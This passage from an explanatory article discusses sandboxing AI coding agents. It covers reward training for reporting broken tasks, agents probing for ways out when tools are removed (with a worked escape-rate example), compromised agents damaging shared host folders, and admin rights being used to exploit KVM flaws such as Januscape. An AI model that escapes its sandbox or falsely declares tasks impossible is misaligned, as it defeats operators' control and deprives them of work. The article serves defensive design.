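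Even so, the finding means that operators should check that a task is possible inside the sandbox before an agent starts on it. For the billing agent, that means checking that the tests run, the libraries load and the instructions do not refer to web pages it cannot open. OpenAI admits that it cannot guarantee this for every task in a large training run, so agents also need an acceptable way to stop. The instructions can list what is unavailable and ask the agent to report anything else it needs.

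OpenAI is expanding its use of training rewards for agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. An agent trained this way might learn to call every difficult task impossible. Mixing in hard tasks known to be solvable would reveal that habit. Operators can also limit how long an agent works on one problem, but the agent will then miss some solutions it would have found with more time.

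Restrictions are most worthwhile on things that lead out of the sandbox. Removing tools that work only inside it can increase escapes, because agents may respond to a restriction by probing for a way out. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in 1,000 includes an escape attempt and 10% of attempts succeed, so 10 runs in 100,000 lead to an escape. If the operator removes the package proxy, attempts triple but only 1% succeed, and escapes fall to 3 in 100,000. If the operator removes a compiler instead, attempts may also triple, but the routes out are unchanged, so escapes rise to 30 in 100,000.

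### More freedom inside the boundary

Supporters of strong sandboxes reply that these sandboxes limit agents less than they seem to, because a good boundary lets operators remove other restrictions. Anthropic makes this argument and publishes a container setup in which Claude Code can work unattended, without approval for each action. In a microVM, the billing agent could install any compiler, change system settings and run programs as administrator. The company could stop maintaining a list of permitted commands, and the agent would less often lack a tool it needs.

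The argument works for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox. It does not cover a folder shared with the host, a password stored in the sandbox or a service outside it. Anthropic says a compromised Claude could still damage the user's files in Cowork's shared folder. It offers modes that let the agent only read those files, or change but not delete them.

Giving an agent more freedom inside a virtual machine can also weaken the boundary around it. An agent with administrator rights could exploit KVM flaws such as Januscape or get past most of Cowork's isolation mechanisms. Before granting those rights, an operator should move any control that must keep working, such as the network filter, outside the guest.

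*Sandlock* suggests a less burdensome way to let an agent change files freely. It is meant to collect all the changes a program makes, show them to the operator, and then keep or discard them. The billing agent could then edit or delete anything in its copy of the source code, and an employee would review the changes once, at the end of the task, instead of approving each command.
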